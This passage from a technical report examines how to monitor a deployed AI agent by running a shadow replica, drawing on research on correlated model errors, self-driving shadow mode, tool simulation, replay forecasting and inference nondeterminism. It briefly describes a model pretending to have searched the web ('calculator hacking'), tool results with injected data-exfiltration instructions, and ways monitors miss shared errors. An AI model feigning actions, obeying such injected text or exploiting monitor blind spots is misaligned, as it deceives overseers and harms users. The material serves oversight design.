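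Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that the mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups. Much of that drop is due to one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. The other 47 programs average about 173. The share with no failures rose more modestly, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. A second model therefore looks much more useful for catching errors peculiar to the first than for catching a misunderstanding that many models share.

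Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Their method compares the number of tests that two programs both fail with the number that chance would produce. If the programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests, the expected overlap is

$$E_{ij} = \frac{F_i F_j}{T}$$

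Two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests would share an average of 1.2 failures by chance, so five shared failures would suggest a common cause. An average of 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts on ordinary tests, and 71.8% did on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This chance calculation treats all tests as equally hard, so part of the excess is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee describe. An operator doesn't need to separate this effect from other causes, because a shared failure stays hidden either way.

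Voting among five programs raised the share that passed every test from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24%. Changing the prompt's style made almost no difference, which suggests that rewording a replica's instructions is a poor substitute for changing its model.

An operator could apply the same method to two agents by running both on tasks with known answers. The existing results transfer less directly to agents because an agent samples a new answer on each run, whereas a finished program makes the same mistake every time on a given input.

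### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies.

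Models' errors overlap in other subjects too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

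These figures show that different models overlap, but not how much an operator gains by replacing a second copy of the same model with a different model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) provides data for that comparison on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The correlation between errors was about 0.91 for two answers from the same model and about 0.59 for answers from two different models. Errors from different models were therefore substantially less correlated, but still far from independent.

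The evidence conflicts on whether stronger models share more errors. Kim and colleagues found that they do. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests, the strongest models had the most distinctive failures, and pairs of weak models overlapped most. The test format may explain part of the conflict. Multiple-choice questions often include one tempting wrong option, which strong models may be especially likely to choose when they err. An agent that must approve, query or reject an invoice also has a short list of options, so Kim and colleagues' less favourable result may be more relevant to it.

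Adding more models has limited value if they all fail on some of the same inputs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%. The estimate is rough because there were so few problems, but it suggests that testing replicas two at a time can make a large group look safer than it is.

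In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The invoice company could ask its two copies, in separate queries, whether a bill is new and whether it is a duplicate. The method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it can't distinguish two models that confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right.

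### Variants with deliberate differences

Computer security researchers have designed how two versions of a program differ, instead of leaving it to chance. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues (2006) run two variants of one program, altered so that a particular kind of attack cannot work on both.

In their simplest example, Cox and colleagues give the two variants separate ranges of memory addresses, so that any address valid in one is invalid in the other. Both variants receive every input. Some attacks send a server an input that makes it use data or code at a specific address. Such an attack must cause an error in at least one variant, and the monitor then stops the system before any output leaves. This works even if the attacker knows exactly how the variants differ.

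The guarantee needs two properties. Normal equivalence means that the variants behave alike on every harmless input. Detection means that any attack of the chosen kind that compromises one variant must produce a visible fault in another. Earlier projects compared two existing web servers, such as Apache and Microsoft's IIS, which had neither property. The servers responded differently to some harmless requests, so one team needed an algorithm to separate those differences from attacks. A replica with a different language model has much the same problem, because it can also differ from the original on harmless inputs.

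Both properties are hard to achieve with agents. Random sampling breaks normal equivalence, and a malicious command in plain English can work on any model that reads English. The variation therefore has to affect something that the attacker must state exactly. *Security through Redundant Data Diversity* (Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, 2008) extended the N-variant approach to attacks that corrupt data by varying the data instead of the program. The invoice company could try something similar with bank account numbers.

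Suppose the deployed agent's supplier register lists account 4417. The replica gets a copy of the register with 1,000 added to every number, so it reads 5417, and the comparison program subtracts 1,000 from any account the replica tries to pay. On a genuine bill, the deployed agent pays 4417 and the replica tries to pay 5417, which the program converts to 4417, so the two match. If a forged invoice asks for payment to account 9020 and both copies follow it, the deployed agent pays 9020, but the replica's payment becomes 8020 after the subtraction, and the comparison program raises an alarm.

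With this scheme, an attack that would otherwise fool both copies in the same way makes them disagree, even if they run the same model. It covers only payments to an account number taken from outside the register, so a hidden command to approve the bill would still get through. It would also cause false alarms if the agent itself compared the invoice's account number with the register, because the replica would find a mismatch on every genuine bill. The company would have to leave that check to ordinary software. The scheme is an illustration and has not been tested as a defence. MELON, which hides the user's task from one of its two runs, covers a wider range of injected commands but offers no comparable guarantee.

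### How different the replica should be

A more different model should share fewer of the deployed agent's errors, but it may also make more errors of its own. Gorbett and colleagues express the balance in a formula. If two models err at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both are wrong at a rate of

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In the invoice example, the deployed agent errs on 240 of 10,000 invoices. The table applies the formula to three possible replicas, with only two decisions per invoice to keep the arithmetic simple. The correlations are averages from Gorbett and colleagues, 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. They measured these on true-or-false claims by reading the models' internal activity, so the values are only a rough guide to invoices.

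| Replica | Errors by the replica | Correlation | Deployed agent's errors exposed | Disagreements to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally accurate | 240 | 0.36 | 150 | 300 |
| Different family, equally accurate | 240 | 0.26 | 173 | 347 |
| Different family, less accurate | 500 | 0.26 | 141 | 543 |

At equal accuracy, a replica from a different family is worth having because it exposes 23 more errors for 47 more checks. The less accurate replica exposes fewer errors than the same-family one and requires more checks. Gorbett and colleagues' measurements also suggest that changing the family may achieve little by itself. With one way of reading the models' internal activity, pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another, different-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for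 same-family pairs.

The table also leaves out harmless differences between two sound ways of doing the same job. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on simulated airline, retail and telecoms tasks and compared their optional tool calls, such as an extra lookup to confirm a booking, which some successful agents make and others skip. Models from other developers made the same choice as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 68% and 83% of the time, and Opus 4.1, also from Anthropic, did so 81% of the time. A monitor that compares every lookup will therefore record many harmless differences even within one family, and considerably more with some models from other developers.

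Moonshot's Kimi K2 was the closest match in those tests, agreeing with Sonnet's optional choices slightly more often than Opus did. Yang and colleagues suspect that some developers train their models on the outputs of others. The fact that a replica's model comes from a different company is therefore weak evidence that the replica will behave differently.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a low-effort way to narrow the choice of model. They collect two models' answers to the same open-ended prompts and measure how much better the texts compress together than separately. The gain is larger when the texts share more structure. Across 38 models, pairs with less shared structure gave fewer identical wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, though the association was modest. Groups of five models chosen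 by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups.

To choose between the final candidates, the company still needs cases with known answers, and the most informative are the agent's past mistakes. A random sample of 1,000 invoices would contain only about 24 errors. The first two replicas in the table would repeat about nine and seven of them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On 240 known errors they would repeat about 90 and 67, a difference of just over two standard deviations. The company would also need to run each candidate on invoices that the agent handled correctly, to learn how many extra disagreements its clerks would have to check.

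## Giving the replica the same inputs without letting it act

A replica needs the deployed agent's inputs and believable responses to its own actions, which never take effect. Developers of self-driving cars faced a similar problem before AI agents existed. While a person drives, driving software in shadow mode receives the camera images and works out how it would steer and brake, but it cannot move the controls. Engineers then compare its choices with the driver's.

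### Shadow mode in self-driving cars

In October 2016, Tesla began fitting new cars with eight cameras and a much faster computer. Teslarati's *Tesla pits human vs. computer while cars operate in 'Shadow Mode'* reported that the driving software in these cars would at first take no action, but would log each time it would have acted so that Tesla could compare its choices with the driver's. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told the press the aim was to improve the software until it drove better than people.

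In a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in February 2018, Tesla said that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were running features in the background "without actuating vehicle controls". Tesla compared these features with its existing driver-assistance system and with human drivers. In the year the letter covered, the company tested no cars in autonomous mode on California's public roads.

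These are a company's claims about its own method. The quoted passages show that a company can run shadow software on a very large scale, but they don't state how often the software and the drivers disagreed, how many faults the comparison exposed or whether disagreement predicted accidents.

Engineers can also use shadow mode to choose which data to keep. A fleet of cars records far more than they can examine, so they can save the recordings of moments when a disagreement occurs. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla with first proposing this for mass-produced cars. The survey also describes combining shadow mode with other filters, such as a search for unusual vehicle movements and a detector trained only on normal driving. In an offline version, engineers run driving software step by step over stored recordings and look for anomalies at set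 points.

The invoice company could do the same by running its replica overnight on the day's stored invoices. This would not slow down the deployed agent, but the company would learn of a wrong payment only after making it.

### Open-loop and closed-loop comparison

Suppose the shadow software would have changed lanes, but the driver didn't. A second later, the cameras still show the view from the original lane. The recording can't show whether the car behind would have braked, and the software must make its next choice from a lane it would already have left.

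There are two ways to handle this. An open-loop comparison keeps the replica on the deployed agent's path and compares single decisions. A closed-loop comparison lets the replica follow the simulated consequences of its own choices and compares whole runs. With $H_t$ for the deployed agent's context at step $t$ and $\pi'$ for the replica's policy, the replica's next action in an open-loop comparison is

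$$A'_t \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid H_t)$$

In a closed-loop comparison, it is

$$A'_t \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid H'_t)$$

Here $H'_t$ is the replica's own context, which consists of its earlier actions and their results. Those actions never took effect, so the operator has to supply the results from somewhere else.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives four reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank driving systems differently. Open-loop tests put the system only in situations that the recorded driver reached. They often penalise choices that differ from the driver's but are just as good, and they usually leave out the reactions of other road users. The fourth reason is that closed-loop results depend on details of the simulator.

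### Whether open-loop scores predict good driving

Researchers have tested this repeatedly, mostly in simulators. For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 steering models to drive in a simulated city. The open-loop score was the average squared difference between a model's steering angle and an expert's along the expert's route. They then let each model drive and counted how often it reached its destination. Among the better half of the models, the strength of the correlation between the two measures was only 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

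Codevilla and colleagues compared two models with similar open-loop errors. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every one. The model that crashed had made a large steering mistake in a turn, which barely affected its average error.

Two changes made the open-loop score more informative. Adding images from cameras pointed 30 degrees to each side raised the correlation to 0.77. Those images resemble the view from a car that has strayed from the route, so they test whether a model can recover. With only the forward camera, a coarser score based on whether the model chose left, right or straight ahead had a correlation of 0.65. Weighting errors by the car's speed did not help.

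Later studies found the same gap with other driving systems. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from real driving records, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that systems trained on human driving did very well in open-loop tests but poorly in closed-loop ones. A simple rule-based system got the best closed-loop scores, though it may have had an advantage because the simulated cars around it followed similar rules. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) also found, on nuPlan, that a rule-based method more than twenty years old beat the leading learned systems in closed-loop driving.

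Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, used longer routes and more measures of driving than Codevilla and colleagues, and found even weaker correlations. They point out that most recorded driving is uneventful, so the average error barely reflects the few dangerous moments. They therefore gave more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by running the model several times with random parts switched off and recording how much its answers varied. The weighting improved the correlation by more than 13% over earlier open-loop measures.

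The choice of measure can matter more than the choice between open and closed loop. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores for systems that other teams had tested both ways. For seven systems, distance from the human driver's path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with closed-loop performance. The negative sign is expected because a smaller distance should mean better driving, but with so few systems the correlation is indistinguishable from zero. For eight systems, a newer open-loop score based on collisions, staying on the road and making progress had a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance.

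Eight systems are a small sample, and there were exceptions. SafeDrive ranked third in the open-loop test but fifth in the closed-loop one. It had the best collision score of the eight but drove so cautiously that it lost points for being slow. Wang and colleagues suggest that small differences can compound. In a four-second open-loop test, a slightly slow car loses about 2% of its score. On a full route, the same car might miss a green light, wait for the next one and run out of time.

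The open-loop test also used recorded traffic, which follows its original path whatever the tested car does. The tested car can cut in front of another and still look safe, because the other driver never has to brake.

Some studies are more favourable to open-loop testing. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which used varied and difficult traffic scenes, the system with the largest open-loop error was also the worst driver, although the system with the smallest error was not the best. Wang and colleagues also cite research by Waymo, another self-driving company, which found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of models, but not across families. If the same is true of AI agents, an open-loop comparison will be more informative when the replica belongs to the deployed agent's own model family.

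Monitoring is also easier than the problem in these studies, where car developers want to know how the shadow software would drive on its own. An operator wants to know whether the deployed agent has made a mistake. The replica doesn't affect what the deployed agent encounters, so an open-loop comparison checks the agent in the situations it actually faced.

The weakness is that the replica also inherits the deployed agent's earlier mistakes. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) cites experiments by Menon and colleagues in which models kept to their goals under pressure but drifted when they continued the records of weaker agents. A replica that reads the deployed agent's history at every step may drift in the same way.

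### Recorded, live and simulated tool results

An agent observes its surroundings through tools, so its inputs are tool results rather than camera images. An operator can supply these results to the replica in three ways, which differ most when the replica makes a tool call that the deployed agent did not.

| Source of results | When the replica repeats a call | When the replica makes a new call | Main risk |
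|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded results | It gets the same result as the deployed agent | No result exists | The replica treats a missing result as an answer |
| Live read-only calls | It gets the current result, which may have changed | It gets a real answer | The replica sees the effects of the deployed agent's actions |
| Simulated tools | It gets the recorded result or an imitation | It gets an invented answer | The answer is believable but false |

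*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) uses recorded tool results to test how agents cope with faulty tools. In a first run, it stores every tool result under the tool's name, the call's arguments and the call's place in the sequence. In later runs, it returns the stored results for matching calls but deliberately alters one of them. Once the agent departs from the recording, its new calls go to the real tools.

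A replica without access to the real tools needs a substitute response when it makes a new call. An empty result is a poor choice because agents often mishandle it. Mazumder and Lia tested five agent set-ups on 120 faults, ten of each of twelve types. On average, the set-ups correctly handled 4.2 of the 10 cases in which a tool wrongly returned nothing and gave no error, compared with 8.6 of the 10 in which a call timed out.

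Suppose the replica asks whether the company has already paid a bill, and the deployed agent never checked. If the stand-in tool returns an empty list because it has no recorded answer, the replica may conclude that the bill is unpaid. An explicit error is safer, but it may also change what the replica does next. The cleanest solution is to stop the run and log the new question as a divergence.

A replica with live read-only access to the ledger can look up past payments correctly, but it may also see payments the deployed agent has just made. If the deployed agent approves a genuine invoice and the replica checks the ledger two seconds later, the ledger already lists the payment. The replica may then reject the invoice as a duplicate, and the monitor records a disagreement that the deployed agent caused. The company can avoid this by letting the replica read a snapshot of the ledger from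 the moment the invoice arrived.

If the replica simulates approving a payment and then checks the ledger, neither the snapshot nor the live ledger will show the approval. The stand-in tools therefore need to record the replica's simulated actions and include their effects in later results.

Read-only access can also have side effects. Opening a message may mark it as read, and a request for a web page can carry private data in the address. In Mazumder and Lia's tests, some tool results contained instructions to send data to an outside site, and agents failed an average of 2.2 cases out of 10. A replica with open web access could leak data even though it cannot change any record, so limiting live calls to the company's own systems is safer.

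**Simulated tools** use another language model to write the results that real tools might have returned. This model can respond to any call, including one that would be dangerous to run, but it may lack the facts. If the replica requests a supplier's past payments, the model could write a realistic list that omits the one payment that matters.

The invoice company could combine the three sources, using recorded results for matching calls, a snapshot for new lookups in its own systems, and simulation for the rest. If the trace also records where each result came from, a clerk can give less weight to a disagreement that depends on a simulated result.

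Replies from people are especially hard to provide to the replica, because suppliers never see what it does. The tianpan.co blog post *The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing* makes the same point about shadow tests of chatbots, but offers no data. If the replica asks a supplier about an invoice that the deployed agent approved, a language model could write the supplier's reply, but the rest of the comparison would then depend on a guess about what a person would say.

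### One invoice compared in two ways

Suppose a cleaning firm sends a bill that the company already paid in May under a different invoice number. The deployed agent checks the purchase order and the service record but not past payments. The company can reset the replica to the deployed agent's path after every step (an open-loop comparison) or let the replica continue on its own path with a snapshot of the ledger.

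| Step | Deployed agent | Replica with resets | Replica left to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the purchase order, which matches the bill | Reads the purchase order | Reads the purchase order |
| 2 | Reads the service record, which also matches | Asks for past payments, but receives the service record instead | Asks for past payments and finds the one from May |
| 3 | Approves the bill | Approves the bill | Queries the bill |

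With resets, the monitor logs one difference, the choice of lookup at step 2. It discards the replica's call, gives the replica the deployed agent's call and result instead, and continues. The replica now has two matching documents in its context and may well approve the bill. If it does, the final decisions will agree, and the duplicate payment will go unnoticed unless someone investigates the different lookup.

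The replica that keeps running reaches a different decision, and the clerk can read the reason in its trace. But this works only because the snapshot contained the correct payment history. If that history had been empty or invented, this replica might have approved the bill too.

Resets keep one difference from causing others. Suppose a replica has a 1% chance of choosing differently at each step of a 50-step run. With resets, the monitor logs an average of 0.5 differences per run. Without them, the replica leaves the deployed agent's path in about 40% of runs. If it never returns, the average number of steps off the path, for a per-step chance $\varepsilon$ and a run of $n$ steps, is

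$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] \approx \frac{\varepsilon n^2}{2}$$

The approximation holds when $\varepsilon n$ is small. In this example, the exact sum gives about 11 steps that differ, most of them only because an earlier step differed.

Resets also use fewer resources and are safer, because the replica never needs a new tool result and the company can run the comparison from recordings alone. The company could sensibly use resets on every invoice and let the replica continue without a reset only when it requests something that could change the decision, such as past payments.

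### OpenAI's replays of recorded conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave. Like a shadow replica, the method runs a model on real inputs without letting its answers reach anyone. OpenAI has measured how far such replays depart from real use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a way to test a new model on recent ChatGPT conversations. The researchers remove identifying details from the conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. A separate model then checks each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. After release, the researchers apply the same checks to the new model's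 real conversations and compare the rates of misbehaviour with those from the test. In this report's terms, this is an open-loop comparison of single responses.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared forecasts from their replays with those from OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble in the past. These tests cover only forbidden content. Across three model releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and the existing tests predicted it in 7 (54%).

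The advantage is smaller when minor changes are included, with 20 of 27 correct compared with 16. A harder baseline to beat is the assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the replays' forecasts were no better than this baseline overall, although they were closer in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes. The replays can therefore detect a large change in behaviour but are too noisy to measure a small one.

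The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but a few were much worse. The largest GPT-5.4 error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own period of real use. Write $r(5.4)$ for the model's real rate of some misbehaviour, and $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for its rate when it answers conversations recorded with GPT-5.2, which is the forecast. The total error then splits into two factors:

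$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} = \frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}$$

The first factor compares GPT-5.4's real behaviour with its replayed behaviour on its own conversations. The model and the kind of conversation are the same in both, so apart from chance, any gap comes from the replay environment (the software and tools around the model). The second factor keeps the environment fixed and changes only the conversations. The two factors can partly cancel if their effects are opposite.

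The replay environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The rate for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have lowered it by a factor of at least eight (21 / 2.5 = 8.4).

This result matters for shadow replicas because GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations is nearly an exact-copy replica. The deployed model and the replayed one had the same weights and the same kind of input, yet one form of misbehaviour was at least eight times as common in real use as in the replay. An operator who saw that gap might conclude that someone had tampered with the deployed agent, when the replica's environment had caused the difference.

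Williams and colleagues think the main cause was that the replays generated text through different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected. An operator should run the replica through the same serving software as the deployed agent where possible. If the replica is meant to check that software, as an exact copy on separate servers is, the operator first needs to replay a period when nothing was wrong to measure the gap.

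The study has two other limits that would affect a monitor. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The method also replays only one response at a time. Early experiments that replayed several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts concerned rates across many conversations. An operator who wants to know how one particular run would have ended cannot rely on that finding.

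### Simulated tools for coding agents

ChatGPT conversations often involve few tools, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one run. At the 1% per-step rate used earlier, a replica would diverge from the deployed agent in 87% of 200-step runs. Williams and colleagues therefore tested simulated tools on about 120,000 recorded Codex runs by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs. GPT-5.5, then unreleased, replayed the final turn of each run, including its tool calls, while another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

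The simulator had four aids:

- It could read the original run, so it could return the recorded result for an identical call and adapt it for a similar one. This also let it reproduce temporary failures, such as a lost connection.
- It had a copy of the project's code from the time of the run, in an isolated environment where it could execute commands that needed nothing from outside.
- It could search a database of tool calls and results from other runs to see what a typical result looked like.
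- It had read-only access to network services, to find out what a call would probably have returned.

The researchers tested realism by showing a separate GPT-5.4-based judge a real and a simulated version of the same turn and asking which was real. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of cases without the aids and 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs with these tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use, which suggests that better tools can remove much of the gap found in the ChatGPT replays.

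The simulator relied partly on the original run, which, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, helps less once the new model takes a very different path. That is also when a monitor needs the information most. Simulated output can also pass the judge's test without being correct. An invented payment history could fool the judge and still lead the replica to the wrong decision. For the invoice company, the ledger snapshot is a better match for the copy of the code, because both return real answers to new questions.

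The tests covered one company's employees and one kind of work. They also required the full state of the code at the time of each run, so a company that doesn't already save the state of its systems could not apply the method to past runs.

### Stand-in tools that fail silently

A simulated tool can also return wrong results because of ordinary programming errors. Voroshilov built a sandbox to test whether an agent at an imaginary Hong Kong investment firm would email people it had no right to contact. The firm's database held 415 invented contacts, and the email tool logged each message and reported success without sending anything. During trial runs, Voroshilov found four faults, none of which produced an error message:

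- If the agent wrote a search in a form the tool didn't recognise, the tool returned no contacts, as though nobody matched.
- If the agent misspelled the name of a field, the tool ignored that part of the search. The agent could receive the whole database while believing that it had filtered it.
- Every request for a client's investment results returned the same believable figures, so the agent had no way to notice a mistake.
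- The database listed the most suitable contacts first and returned only 50, so even a very broad search never reached the people whom the agent was forbidden to contact.

The last fault made the agent look safer than it was, and no test failed because of it. Voroshilov found it by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent, and threw out 51 runs in all. The corrected version reports errors openly, and a script makes 15 checks before each run.

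In a shadow replica, the first three faults would tend to cause false alarms, because the replica would act on information the deployed agent never had. A fault like the fourth could hide a real problem. For example, if a replica tried to pay a forbidden supplier but its stand-in search never returned one, its trace would look harmless.

A shadow replica has an advantage over Voroshilov's sandbox because its operator has the real tools' results. The company can send each of the deployed agent's recorded lookups to the stand-in tools and check that the results match. That would catch the identical figures and the mishandled searches if the deployed agent had made similar calls. The company would need to write its own tests, including misspelled and unusually broad searches, to cover calls the agent never makes.

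### How the surrounding software affects the model

The way a tool result is presented can change what an agent does, even when the result is accurate. In *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents*, Yi and Song (2027) kept the model and task the same and varied the harness, the software that passes information between a model and its tools. One version showed the raw output of every command, another organised the output into a summary, and a third blocked risky commands and reported blocking them.

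At several points in a coding task, Yi and Song asked the model to describe the state of the work, predict what would happen next and recommend an action. The answers depended on the harness. They sorted 840 matched pairs of answers by how much the model's views of the task differed. The recommended actions fell into different broad categories in 28% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest differences, and in 59.5% of pairs in the quarter with the largest.

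These were the model's forecasts about imagined steps, so they don't show how often two live agents would act differently. The link between beliefs and actions is also only a correlation. But the experiment shows that a replica can disagree with an identical agent because a stand-in tool words its results differently.

The version that blocked commands is the closest to a sandbox. After it blocked a risky command, the model proposed another of the same kind within three steps in 42 of 60 cases. If the replica's payment tool returned "blocked" where the real one returns success, the replica might keep trying to pay while the deployed agent moved on to the next invoice. The replica's tool should therefore return the same confirmation as the real one, with the same layout and reference number format.

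## How much identical copies disagree when nothing is wrong

Two sound copies of an agent will sometimes disagree even when they receive the same inputs and the replica's stand-in tools work perfectly. An operator needs to know how large this baseline disagreement is and what causes it.

### Random sampling

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of approving an invoice and a 30% chance of querying it. Two copies that sample independently will disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. If the chance of approval is 99%, they will disagree about 2% of the time. Most disagreements caused by sampling therefore occur on doubtful cases.

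Setting the temperature to zero stops the random draws, but customers who rent a model can't always do this. OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. A nonzero temperature also doesn't always make runs differ noticeably. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro at a temperature of 0.7 and got identical sequences of actions in more than 99% of runs. The runs began to vary only after Mehta changed a second sampling setting.

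### How rounding can change a decision

Even at temperature zero, two copies can choose different tokens because of rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, scores each of two possible next tokens by adding four numbers, and picks the token with the higher score.

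| | Score for "approve" | Score for "query" |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to add | 8.02, 0.004, 0.004, 0.004 | 8.00, 0.006, 0.006, 0.006 |
| Exact total | 8.032 | 8.018 |
| Added in two pairs | 8.03 | 8.02 |
| Added one at a time | 8.02 | 8.03 |

When the machine adds the numbers one at a time, each 0.004 is too small to change 8.02, so all three are lost. Each 0.006 is just large enough to round up, so "query" gains 0.03 instead of 0.018 and wins. When the machine adds in pairs, it combines two of the small numbers before adding them to the large one, and "approve" wins.

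Two tokens rarely have such close scores, but an agent may generate thousands of tokens in a run, and one flip is enough to make the copies diverge. Each new token depends on the text the model has already generated, so the copy that wrote "query" goes on to write a question to the supplier.

### Why server load changes the order of additions

A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, which grows and shrinks with demand. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect of batch size using a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in its batch, the chip splits it between two processors, and each adds one pair. If the batch has four rows, each processor has enough work to take whole rows, and it adds the numbers in a row one at a time. These are the two orders in the table above, so the same invoice could get a different decision at a busy time than at a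 quiet one.

A customer can get different outputs for the same request because the server processes it in a batch with other requests, and those change. A server given exactly the same batch produces the same output. Engineers often blame the variation on parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines showed that this explanation is wrong for language models. Repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave exactly the same result each time, and generating text normally involves no step whose result depends on which processor finishes first.

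In September 2025, Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a large version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 distinct answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but a monitor that compares exact text would count them as a disagreement.

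Once identical copies produce a different token, their answers diverge quickly. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran a small Llama model on 350 requests, first one at a time and then under load. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further stretch of matching text.

Final answers change much less often than wording. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, again at temperature zero. The wording changed on 790 problems (60%) for a Qwen model and 484 (37%) for a Llama model, but the final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%) and 16 (1.2%). Comparing final answers instead of text would have removed more than 95% of these harmless disagreements.

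### Expert routing and different hardware

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. When two experts score almost equally, a rounding error can change which one the router picks, just as it can change which of two tokens the model outputs. A different part of the network then processes the token, which can change the result much more than the rounding error alone. In some designs, each expert also processes only a limited number of tokens per batch, so other customers' requests in the same batch can keep a token from reaching the expert the router chose.

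The Qwen model Xin and colleagues tested has this design and the Llama model does not, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute the extra changes to routing. How serving software runs the experts' calculations also depends on batch size, but this probably didn't cause the extra changes, because the 18 configurations Xin and colleagues compared for the Qwen model all gave identical results.

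Differences in hardware can also make identical copies disagree. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that responses changed with the number and version of the GPUs, the chips that run most language models. Responses varied most in models that reason at length before answering, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning. Running an exact copy on another company's cloud may therefore raise the baseline rate of disagreement.

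### Clocks, live data and slow tools

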